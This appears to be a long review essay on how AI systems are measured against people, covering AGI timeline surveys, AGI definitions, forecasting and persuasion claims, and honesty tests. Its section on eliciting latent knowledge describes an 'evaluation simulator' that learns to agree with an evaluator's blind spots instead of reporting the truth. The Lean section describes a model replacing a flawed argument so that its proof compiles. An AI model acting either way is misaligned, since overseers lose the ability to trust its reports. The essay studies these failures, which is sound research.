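The dates are in the wrong order, because if an occupation is a task or a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and full automation of occupations can't come later. Grace and colleagues found this surprising and don't know the cause. They suggest that people may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have been thinking of adoption despite the instructions. Also, before the question about all occupations, participants considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind.

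The form of the answer also affected the estimates. Some participants gave the year in which the probability would reach 50%, while others gave probabilities for fixed years. For the every-task question, the first group's answers implied a 50% probability within 17 years (about 2040), and the second group's within 34 years (about 2057). Grace and colleagues give the two groups equal weight because they don't know which method is more accurate.

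Seeing only one version of the question gives readers a misleading picture of what researchers expect. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that the every-task date has been far more widely reported than the occupations date. Its analysis of the 2023 answers pools both versions and arrives at 2073, though it also fits and combines the individual forecasts differently. The every-task date moved 18 years closer between 2022 and 2024, but in the 2024 round the two wordings produced dates three times that far apart.

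The latest dates are also weaker evidence of current opinion than their publication date suggests, because the answers were more than 18 months old when published. Portfolio reports a response rate of 10%, and the survey probably underrepresents researchers at leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences it recruited from.

### Two forecasts of "AGI"

Forecasters who use the same word can also be predicting different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that does two things:

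1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
2. It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

This definition combines the all-tasks and most-tasks rules, since the system has to succeed in every occupation but may fail up to a tenth of the tasks in each. It could therefore be an AGI without being able to replace any worker completely. AI Impacts requires the system to be cheaper than people, but this definition does not. If an accountant costs $50 an hour, the system may cost $250.

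The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they do, a median date of 2050. Combining the two medians suggests only about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050. The forecast is about the panel's future opinion, so it depends on how strictly members apply the definition. A footnote to the same post summarises that definition as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of tasks, a much higher standard than the 90th percentile.

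The forecasting website Metaculus has a long-running question about the first general AI system, with criteria that resemble a fixed list of faculties. A single system has to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges use text, images and audio to try to tell it from a person. It also has to direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car, average 90% on a broad set of academic questions with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems.

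A system that outperformed professionals in every office job could fail Metaculus's criteria because it couldn't assemble the car. Another could pass all four tests and still be very bad at running an audit or planning a marketing campaign. So Metaculus and the institute's panel could give different dates for AGI without disagreeing about how fast AI will improve. Metaculus's criteria are easier to check, but they leave out most of the work that the institute's definition covers.

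The institute's date is also hard to reconcile with AI Impacts' date of 2042 for AI doing every task. Doing every task better and more cheaply than people seems harder than doing 90% of non-physical tasks at up to five times the cost, yet AI Impacts' date is eight years earlier. The institute's higher standard of skill and differences between the people who answered may each explain part of this.

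### Are people the wrong yardstick?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, think all these definitions set the wrong goal. In their view, human intelligence isn't general. Evolution prepared people for a narrow range of tasks that helped them survive, and people overlook everything outside that range because they can't do it. Even the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since ordinary computer programs easily beat him. A goal based on human abilities would also omit useful tasks that nobody can do.

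According to the paper, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have little of each, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right, but the same is true of any machine that anyone could build. Their answer refutes the idea that people can do everything, but few definitions of AGI depend on that idea.

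A better reply is that people are the only known example of broad competence. Hendrycks and colleagues use this example to justify starting from human abilities. Without it, a tester would have to invent a list of important abilities and decide how good is good enough. Burnell and colleagues accept that some human abilities may not matter for machines and that machines will have abilities people lack, so their argument supports using human abilities as a starting point rather than a limit. An employer or government also needs human scores to judge whether a system could do people's jobs, whether or not human intelligence deserves to be called general.

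Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence. Such a system could learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they can't. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills. This measure has an advantage over a fixed list of tests, because developers can prepare a system for known tasks more easily than for unfamiliar ones.

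However, the definition still needs human scores to determine when a system has exceeded people. It also doesn't specify which tasks outside the human range count as useful, or how skilled a system must become before it counts as having learned a task. Suppose one system reaches club level at chess in an hour and grandmaster level in a month, while another takes a day to reach club level and a week to reach grandmaster level. Which one learns faster depends on the level chosen. Testers would also have to combine learning speeds across tasks. A system that learns most things quickly but can't learn to negotiate would again pass or fail depending on whether they required all tasks, most tasks or the most valuable ones.

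## Truthfulness and honesty when human judges cannot check the answer

Tests of truthfulness usually rely on a human judge or on an answer key that people wrote. When a system becomes better than people at a task and knows more than its graders, their judgments are no longer a measure of truth, because a high score may show only that the system is good at predicting those judgments.

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the resulting training problem "eliciting latent knowledge". The task is to train a capable system to report what it believes, even about facts its developers can't observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* states the problem mathematically and proves two theorems about it.

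### Two policies that fit the same feedback

In one of the paper's examples, an agent learns to label code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's labels. Later the agent gets code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. It may have learned to give the correct label or the label the engineer would give. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind of agent an evaluation simulator.

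In a version with made-up numbers, the engineer correctly labels all 1,000 training snippets. Of 1,000 new snippets, 400 have a subtle bug that the engineer misses and 600 have no bugs. Both agents can recognise every bug.

| | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the engineer in training | 100% | 100% |
| Matches the engineer on new code | 60% | 100% |
| Gives the true label on new code | 100% | 60% |

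If the engineer grades the new answers, the simulator scores 40 points higher, although it has approved 400 programs that it can identify as broken. A larger test wouldn't help, since the engineer would make the same mistakes on the extra snippets.

### The argument and its two theorems

The argument has five premises.

1. The evaluator can't observe some of the facts that the questions are about.
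2. The evaluator rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess.
3. During training, that best guess is always right.
4. Outside training, it is sometimes wrong.
5. The training method is indifferent between agents that do equally well in training.

The first premise can hold even when both sides have the same data. In another of the paper's examples, a drone's AI can work out the shapes of nearby objects from raw laser measurements, but the human operator who receives the same measurements can't interpret them. The second premise favors the evaluator by assuming that they report every best guess sincerely and base it on an accurate model of the world.

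An agent gets full reward either by telling the truth or by agreeing with the evaluator (third premise), but these two goals lead to different answers on some new questions (fourth premise). The training may therefore produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent, even though the evaluator made no mistakes in training (Theorem 5.2).

Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make mistakes in training. If those mistakes are learnable, every agent that earns the highest possible expected reward is a dishonest evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth.

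Suppose the engineer misses 60% of bugs of a certain type. When the agent detects such a bug, answering "correct" scores an average of 0.6 points and answering "incorrect" scores 0.4, so the dishonest answer scores higher on average. The honest answer would score higher if the engineer missed only 40% of these bugs.

The evaluator's overall error rate can therefore be a poor guide to whether dishonesty will score best. If an engineer mislabels a random 10% of snippets, the agent still scores best by being honest, because it can't predict the errors. But if the engineer is wrong on only 1% of snippets and always misses the same recognisable bug, the agent scores best by being dishonest about that bug.

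However, the theorem guarantees less than it seems to. A single dishonest answer makes an agent dishonest, so the agent trained by the second engineer could be dishonest on only 1% of snippets and still count as dishonest under the theorem. The theorem also applies only to agents with the highest possible reward. An honest agent would earn 99% of that reward in this case, and a real training run might stop there, before the agent learns the engineer's blind spot.

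### How much depends on the assumptions

Theorem 5.2 relies heavily on the assumption of indifference, which Friedl and colleagues define to mean that, for all the developers know, the training could produce either agent. Given that premise, it isn't surprising that developers can't be certain of getting the honest one. The proof's contribution is to show that perfect feedback in training isn't enough to separate the two agents.

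Real training methods probably favour some policies over others, such as those that are easier to learn. This might favour honesty, because a simulator has to learn about the engineer's weaknesses as well as about code. But if the engineer relies on a few simple checks, imitating those could be easier than learning to find every bug. The paper calls for experiments to determine which effect is stronger.

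The theorems also assume that the feedback depends only on behaviour. A developer who could read an agent's beliefs from its internal activations could reward answers that match them, and such training wouldn't be indifferent. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on this, but Cooney and colleagues found that existing detectors often fail on models trained to lie. A detector used to give rewards is also an evaluator, and an agent could learn to exploit its mistakes.

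The third assumption is that people and the system share a vocabulary of facts, which makes the problem easier than it may be in practice. An engineer might ask whether a program is "secure" when the system represents fifty kinds of attack but not security in general, and it would be unclear what an honest answer is. Dropping the assumption gives developers no more reason for confidence, but the theorems would no longer apply as stated, because they define honesty using a variable that people and the system share.

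The paper's title overstates its result. Theorem 5.2 shows that the training cannot guarantee an honest agent, though it could still produce one. The theorem does not give the probability that the agent will be honest, and the paper includes no experiment on whether current language models simulate their evaluators. One way to avoid the theorem's conclusion would be to find an evaluator that makes no mistakes during training or outside it, which is a reason to look for substitutes for human judges.

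### Consistency checks

A judge who doesn't know the right answer can sometimes show that a system's answers can't all be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turn this into a general test. They look for a relation P between questions that guarantees a relation Q between the true answers. A system f is consistent if

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

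For example, a team can't win the football World Cup without getting through the group stage. A system that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must therefore give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one forecast is wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

Chess is a good place to try this because programs play far better than people, but the rules make some positions obviously equivalent. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, which scores positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win).

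| Two positions that should get the same evaluation | Positions tested | Differ by over 0.05 | Differ by over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board rotated or reflected, with no pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Before and after the program's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Before and after the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| The two players' positions swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

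Large contradictions were rare, appearing in about 180 of 200,000 positions (0.09%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but its estimate fell to 0% after the move it recommended was played. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures only by a factor of three to seven. A search designed to find contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did.

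To test legal judgments, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again with the suspects' criminal records changed. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model denied bail with the original record but granted it with a worse one. Lawyers may disagree about who deserves bail, but almost everyone agrees that an extra crime should not improve a suspect's chances of getting it.

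They also tested forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which are now old models. GPT-4 had "strong" violations on 10.9% of pairs where one question was the negation of the other, and on 58.8% of tests of Bayes' rule, which requires P(A | B)P(B) = P(B | A)P(A). Fluri and colleagues take this as a sign that complex checks may keep exposing errors as models improve. However, the two thresholds aren't equally strict. A pair of negated questions counts as a strong violation if the two probabilities add up to more than 20 percentage points above or below 100%. The measure for Bayes' rule is the square root of the difference between the two sides, so they need to differ by only 4 points. Some of the gap between the two rates must come from this difference in thresholds.

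Passing a consistency check doesn't show that an answer is true. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% probability, whatever the conditions, satisfies both of these rules but is useless. Developers can also train for particular checks. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations on negated questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The rise is only five questions out of 104, so it is weak evidence of harm, but consistency clearly didn't improve in general.

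Consistency checks can expose an evaluation simulator only if the evaluator it imitates is inconsistent. Suppose a tester rewrites the 400 broken snippets without changing what they do, and this makes the bug obvious to the engineer in 100 of them. The simulator would call those 100 snippets correct in one form and incorrect in the other, while the honest agent would give the same label both times. The check would not reveal the other 300 bugs, because the engineer misses them in both forms.

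### Waiting for the event

Nobody can observe the outcome when a system makes a forecast, but the evaluator can wait to see what happens, so the score doesn't have to depend on anyone's best guess. People still have to write a clear question and read the result correctly, though this is usually much easier than making the forecast.

Showing that one forecaster is better than another can take many events. Suppose a system gives 70% to a series of independent events that each have a 70% chance of happening, while human experts give 60%. The system's expected Brier score is better by (0.7 − 0.6)², or 0.01 per event. The difference on a single event varies much more than that, with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the expected lead reaches two standard errors only after about 340 events. If the questions are about the same election or war, their results are correlated and testers need more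 questions.

We can't always check a prediction by waiting to see what happens. If a judge jails a suspect because a system predicts another crime, nobody will learn what the suspect would have done if released. Some predictions, such as a forecast of a bank run, change the outcome. Questions about 2050 won't be settled in time to guide decisions today. A system's good record on questions that resolve within months is some evidence that it can forecast further ahead, but it might have learned to forecast well only where it received feedback.

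### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a program can check a proof even when human judges can't follow it. Proof assistants such as Lean check every step of a proof written in their own formal language. If the proof assistant is sound and accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a release of results from an unreleased model. The release had 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated a central argument, and revised another 14. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave the number of withdrawals as three and reported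 that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI has promised to add more Lean proofs, so the share may have risen since that count.

Coverage by Lean proofs seems uneven. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts related to number theory and found that only one had a Lean proof, Infobae reports. At a uniform rate of 42%, about 13 would have had one.

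The remaining results depend on human experts, who can wrongly accept or reject them. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented a model's attempts at ten research problems and acknowledged that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) notes that OpenAI first considered one attempt likely to be correct, then reassessed it after expert criticism. Experts may also reject a valid proof because they can't understand how it is written. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says that a senior colleague found one of the October papers so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. If developers used such verdicts as feedback, they would reward clear writing as well as valid proofs.

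A Lean proof avoids these problems only for the statement that Lean checks. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) distinguishes the claim in a paper, the formal version that the computer runs, and the computer's verdict. The verdict is reliable about the formal version, but it does not show that the formal version matches the paper's claim.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example of a wrong argument for a true theorem being turned into a valid Lean proof. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. It is true that p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1, but the proof they gave to GPT-6 Astra relied on the false factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this equals −1, whereas p(0) = 1. They asked the model to write that argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

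Lean can't check whether a translation is faithful, which resembles the engineer's blind spot. A system that only needs to pass Lean's check can either translate the argument or replace it with one that works. When the original argument is wrong, only a replacement passes. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* warns that revising a translation until it compiles pushes AI systems toward such replacements. It also cites a 2026 project that translated 26 textbooks into Lean and relied mainly on other AIs to check the meaning. The translations contained many incorrect statements.

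A much more important proof also has a mismatch. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and published both a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues found that the two differ, though they don't claim that the paper is wrong. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function, but the closest Lean result needs m + 5, so it doesn't establish the paper's bound. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Lean proof is therefore strong evidence for the theorem but much weaker evidence for the written argument.

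Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This rules out a program that translates every such text correctly into formal statements, but experts can still check whether a particular formal statement has the intended meaning.

Checking a theorem's formal statement can take far less reading than checking its proof. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) examined ten proofs that OpenAI released in August 2026. To confirm that the formal statements match the claims, a person has to read only about 57 kilobytes of the 21.6 megabytes of Lean code (0.263%). But the 38 theorem statements rely on 218 definitions written for the release, and an error in a definition could change the meaning of any theorem that uses it. According to OpenAI's records, no human expert in the field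 had checked this part.

Testers could instead count only the proofs that compile, but *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) warns that this introduces a different bias. A proof may fail to compile because of the version of the mathematical library it was checked against. The score would then partly measure how well the library suits the problems.

Even a proof of a faithful formal statement may establish less than the announcement claims. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, which is part of another famous problem, this one in mathematical physics. A committee of five physicists at first withheld the 1,147-page proof, then released the Lean code and later the manuscript. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a post on a critic's blog, says that the committee's assessments of this result mainly check that the Lean code agrees with the written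 claims. An earlier post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that OpenAI proved only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem excludes unless the solver also establishes further properties. The author is openly hostile to OpenAI, but the objection doesn't depend on any error in the proof. To assess it, physicists have to compare the theorem with the official problem, which Lean can't do.

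## Published claims restated with their assumptions

A reader can check a claim about an AI system only if the source states the tasks, people and conditions behind the claim, and sources often leave some of these out. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviews 115 human baselines used to evaluate AI models. It concludes that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure the difference between people and AI robustly, although developers and researchers often claim "super-human" performance.

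The review used a checklist that covers how testers design, run and report a baseline. Its advice includes calculating in advance how many people to test, avoiding bias in recruitment, motivating participants, and reporting both the uncertainty and any changes made to the test for people. If experts' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and a system truly leads the average expert by 5 points, a tester needs about 32 experts to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant lead. With five experts the chance is only about 20%, so failing to find a significant difference would be very weak evidence that the system has no lead.

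### What developers' reports leave out

Developers usually publish their safety tests in a model report, also called a system card. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. The table shows what the standard requires when a developer compares the model with people.

| | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
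|---|---|---|
| Participants | number and qualifications | how the tester recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Scores | a suitable statistic, such as the mean | uncertainty, the reason for choosing that statistic, and differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | time allowed and resources available | incentives, time actually spent, and any problems |

Under STREAM, a developer without a human baseline has to explain why (legal restrictions on who may see the questions, for example) and offer another comparison. STREAM grades only the reporting, so an accurate description of a bad baseline can still earn full credit.

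The standard's sample passages show why uncertainty matters in both the expert and model scores. Fifteen invented experts average 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%, and an invented model averages 47.3%, with an interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. The experts' interval is about twice as wide, so running the model more often would add little precision to the comparison, and the developer would have to test more experts instead.

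*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), by three of STREAM's authors, applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published in spring 2025, before STREAM existed. Of 23 requirements, eight were fully met by at least one report and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the other seven, which include giving a sample question and saying what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. Reports met fewer requirements for any single benchmark. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable requirements for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another, while the Gemini report met no more than 5 of 19 for any benchmark.

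The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues made the scores much easier to interpret by adding published expert scores. The model was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. But the comparison on the virology test favours the model, because the experts took a harder version in which they had to pick every correct option instead of just one.

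The same choice of format hid o3's improvement in virology over its predecessor, o1. OpenAI used the easier version of the test, on which both models scored 59%. On the harder version, which the test's developers recommended after OpenAI had published its report, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Developers may have good reasons for some omissions. A sample question could reveal dangerous information or leak into training data, and the methods testers used to get the best performance from a model may be commercially valuable. Reed and colleagues suggest redacting the question or showing the details to an independent party who can vouch for them. These reasons don't explain why a report would omit expert scores that are already public. The comparison covers only three reports, chosen partly because they were unusually detailed. Reed and colleagues think reporting has improved over time.

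### Superhuman forecasting

In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety announced FiveThirtyNine, a "superhuman" forecasting bot that combined GPT-4o with a search engine and instructions for weighing evidence. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested it on 177 Metaculus questions whose answers were already known. Its accuracy was 87.7%, give or take 1.4 points, compared with 87.0% for the combined forecast of Metaculus users, a difference equivalent to about one question.

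The claim therefore also depended on Phan and colleagues' reasoning that "since crowds are for the most part superhuman, so is FiveThirtyNine". FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* defines a superhuman forecaster more strictly, as one that consistently beats the crowd on many randomly selected questions, and a human-level forecaster as one that performs on par with it. By that definition, the same result would make FiveThirtyNine human-level. FutureSearch builds AI forecasters and declared a conflict of interest. One reader objected that a crowd is an unfairly high bar. Both definitions are usable, but readers can't tell from the word "superhuman" which one applies.

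The choice of measure also helped the bot. Accuracy usually means the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, so a forecast of 51% counts as much as one of 99%. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of research by Metaculus, gives the Brier scores, where lower is better. The crowd scored 0.0952 and the bot scored slightly worse, at 0.0999. The bot moved ahead, with 0.0934, only after its developers adjusted its probabilities with a fitted curve, a method called Platt scaling that nobody applied to the crowd's forecasts.

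A more serious problem is that the events had already happened when the bot was tested. Phan and colleagues let it read only articles published before a certain date, but search engines sometimes get dates wrong, and an article from March can contain an update from May. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives this leakage of later information as one of two broad reasons to distrust claims that language models match human forecasters. The other is that success on a test may not carry over to real forecasting. An informal attempt to reproduce the FiveThirtyNine result on different questions failed.

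Claims to match human performance need a stated margin, as do claims to exceed it. FutureSearch describes another 2024 study in which two groups of forecasters counted as equivalent if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. The human crowd scored 0.19. Someone who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25 and therefore count as equivalent to the crowd.

The 2026 claim has much better evidence. On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Entrants made their forecasts before the outcomes were known, so no AI could have found the answers in its training data or in a wrongly dated article.

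| | FiveThirtyNine, 2024 | Metaculus Cup, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 177 past questions | live questions over about four months |
| Reference group | combined forecast of Metaculus users | hundreds of entrants |
| Conditions | outcomes already known, search limited by date | outcomes unknown |
| Measure | accuracy | points for staying closest to the outcome for longest |
| Margin | 0.7 percentage points | first place |
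| Not stated | scores of individual forecasters | number of questions, number of bots, winner's lead |

The 2024 evidence supports only the claim that a simple bot did about as well as a crowd on 177 questions, and only if no answers leaked. The announcement also contained the claim that the bot was better than experienced forecasters, but no individual scores to support it. The Cup results support a stronger conclusion, that the best bots can now compete with the best entrants in a live contest.

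It doesn't show that AI is better than the best human forecasters. Hindustan Times notes that the entrants aren't necessarily the world's best and that a four-month contest doesn't test forecasts over years. Luck matters too, and *AI forecasting in 2026* had warned that rankings in recent Cups were noisy because the samples were small. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such wins to exhibition results.

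Direct comparisons favoured people until shortly before the Cup. In four quarterly tournaments from 2024 to 2025, Metaculus matched a team of its top forecasters, called Pros, against a team of the best bots. The Pros led each time, though in one quarter the 95% interval just included a tie. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that in spring 2026, ten Pros still did better than the bots on 99 of the questions the bots were given. The bots may have overtaken the Pros since then, but the Cup is weak evidence of that because it is a single seasonal contest.

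The Forecasting Research Institute suggested in July 2026 that AI had reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its continuously updated test, meaning that the difference wasn't statistically detectable. Warren Hatch objects that the superforecasters answered entirely different questions from the newer models, two years earlier. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, he asks for a contest with the same questions, starting time, information and scoring rules. Hatch's company, Good Judgment, sells superforecasts, so he has an interest in the answer, but his conditions are reasonable. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says more confidently that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, but that nobody has shown this for conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

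### Superhuman persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), which first appeared in June 2026, supports its main claim much better. The study analysed 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on political attitudes, each participant rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, talked to a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, then rated it again. Participants weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

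| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7–9.7) |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1–7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1–6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5–5.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3–7.5) |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, averaged eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The table's figure for coached debaters comes from a comparison within their own experiment. Measured the same way, the AI's lead before coaching was 6.0 points, so coaching seems to have narrowed the gap, but the improvement in the debaters' own effect was not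 statistically significant.

These baselines meet most of STREAM's criteria. Hackenburg and colleagues report who the persuaders were, how they prepared, what they earned and how uncertain the results are. They also checked whether any individual persuader beat the AI. None of their 318 individual estimates exceeded the AI's average, but the statistical model pulls noisy estimates towards the group's average, which makes it harder for anyone to stand out. Without that adjustment, three persuaders did significantly better than the AI. If everyone were exactly as good as the AI, about 16 would be expected to do so by chance, so there is little sign that any of them was better than the AI.

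The AI's lead depends on speed and length. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The constrained AI had longer conversations, 6.4 turns against 4.7, so it probably still wrote more in total. The study therefore doesn't show that AI makes better use of each word than a champion debater. For a campaign choosing between debaters and AI, the unconstrained result is more relevant, since the campaign would have no reason to slow the AI down.

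Persuasiveness is also weak evidence of truthfulness. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which partners had made more false claims. The first finding is a correlation across conditions, so it doesn't prove that making more claims causes more persuasion, but a system could plausibly become more persuasive by making more claims without making them more accurate.

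The claim that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children compares increases over a control group, not total donations. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. On average, people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more, a ratio of about 3.2. If the control group had given 40 pence, for example, the averages would have been 61.3 and 46.6 pence, and the AI would have raised about 32% more than the canvassers. The difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1) is a safer summary than the ratio, because the canvassers' own effect is very uncertain (1.5 to 11.6 pence).

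Most of the effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. The AI's remaining lead was 1.5 points. In a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect.

The results support the conclusion in the paper's title, at least for the kinds of experts tested. Frontier AI systems were more persuasive than these experts in typed conversations between strangers. The results don't establish the broader claim that AI is superhuman at persuasion, because the study didn't cover speech, existing relationships, large donations, or groups such as experienced politicians and salespeople. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge all of these limits.

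### Improved honesty

"Models are becoming more honest" could describe several results that may have little in common. Two examples are the published OpenAI and Anthropic results discussed earlier.

| | OpenAI's small models | Anthropic's honesty training |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 4,326 short factual questions | five settings chosen because the models were dishonest in them |
| Compares answers with | stored answers | evidence of what the model believes |
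| Measure | share of wrong answers | share of honest replies |
| Change | 75% to 26% | 27% to 65% |

OpenAI's figures support the claim that gpt-5-thinking-mini hallucinates less than o4-mini on these questions. It is also right on 46% of the questions it answers, compared with 24% for o4-mini. The test doesn't measure what the models believe, so these results aren't evidence that gpt-5-thinking-mini is more honest.

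Anthropic's figures concern honesty. They support the claim that training and prompting together made the tested models contradict their apparent beliefs less often in these five settings, but they don't show how honest Claude is in ordinary use.

An improvement in one measure can also hide a decline in another. Suppose an old model gives 20 sincere but false answers in 100 conversations and pretends not to know something twice. Its successor gives 8 sincere but false answers in 100 conversations and pretends not to know something 10 times. The developer could announce 60% fewer hallucinations, while a critic could report five times as many lies. If both models gave five true but misleading answers, neither measure would count them, although they might be the only answers that deceived users. Anyone writing a headline about honesty therefore needs to state whether the tester compared the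 answers with the facts, with the model's beliefs, or with what the user ended up believing.

### The case for short headlines

Developers can reasonably reply that no headline has room for all of a claim's assumptions. Phan and colleagues defended the word "superhuman" by comparing their bot with image classifiers, which researchers call superhuman on the ImageNet benchmark even though specially altered pictures can fool them. They said they weren't claiming that the bot was superhuman in every respect, and their announcement listed several weaknesses, including poor forecasts of very recent events. A short label can be useful if readers know the convention behind it and can find the details.

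The analogy works better for ImageNet because "superhuman on ImageNet" names the test, whereas "superhuman forecasting" names a whole field. "AI bot matches Metaculus crowd on 177 past questions" gives the missing reference group, tasks and most important condition in only nine words. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly put "text-based dialogue" in their title.
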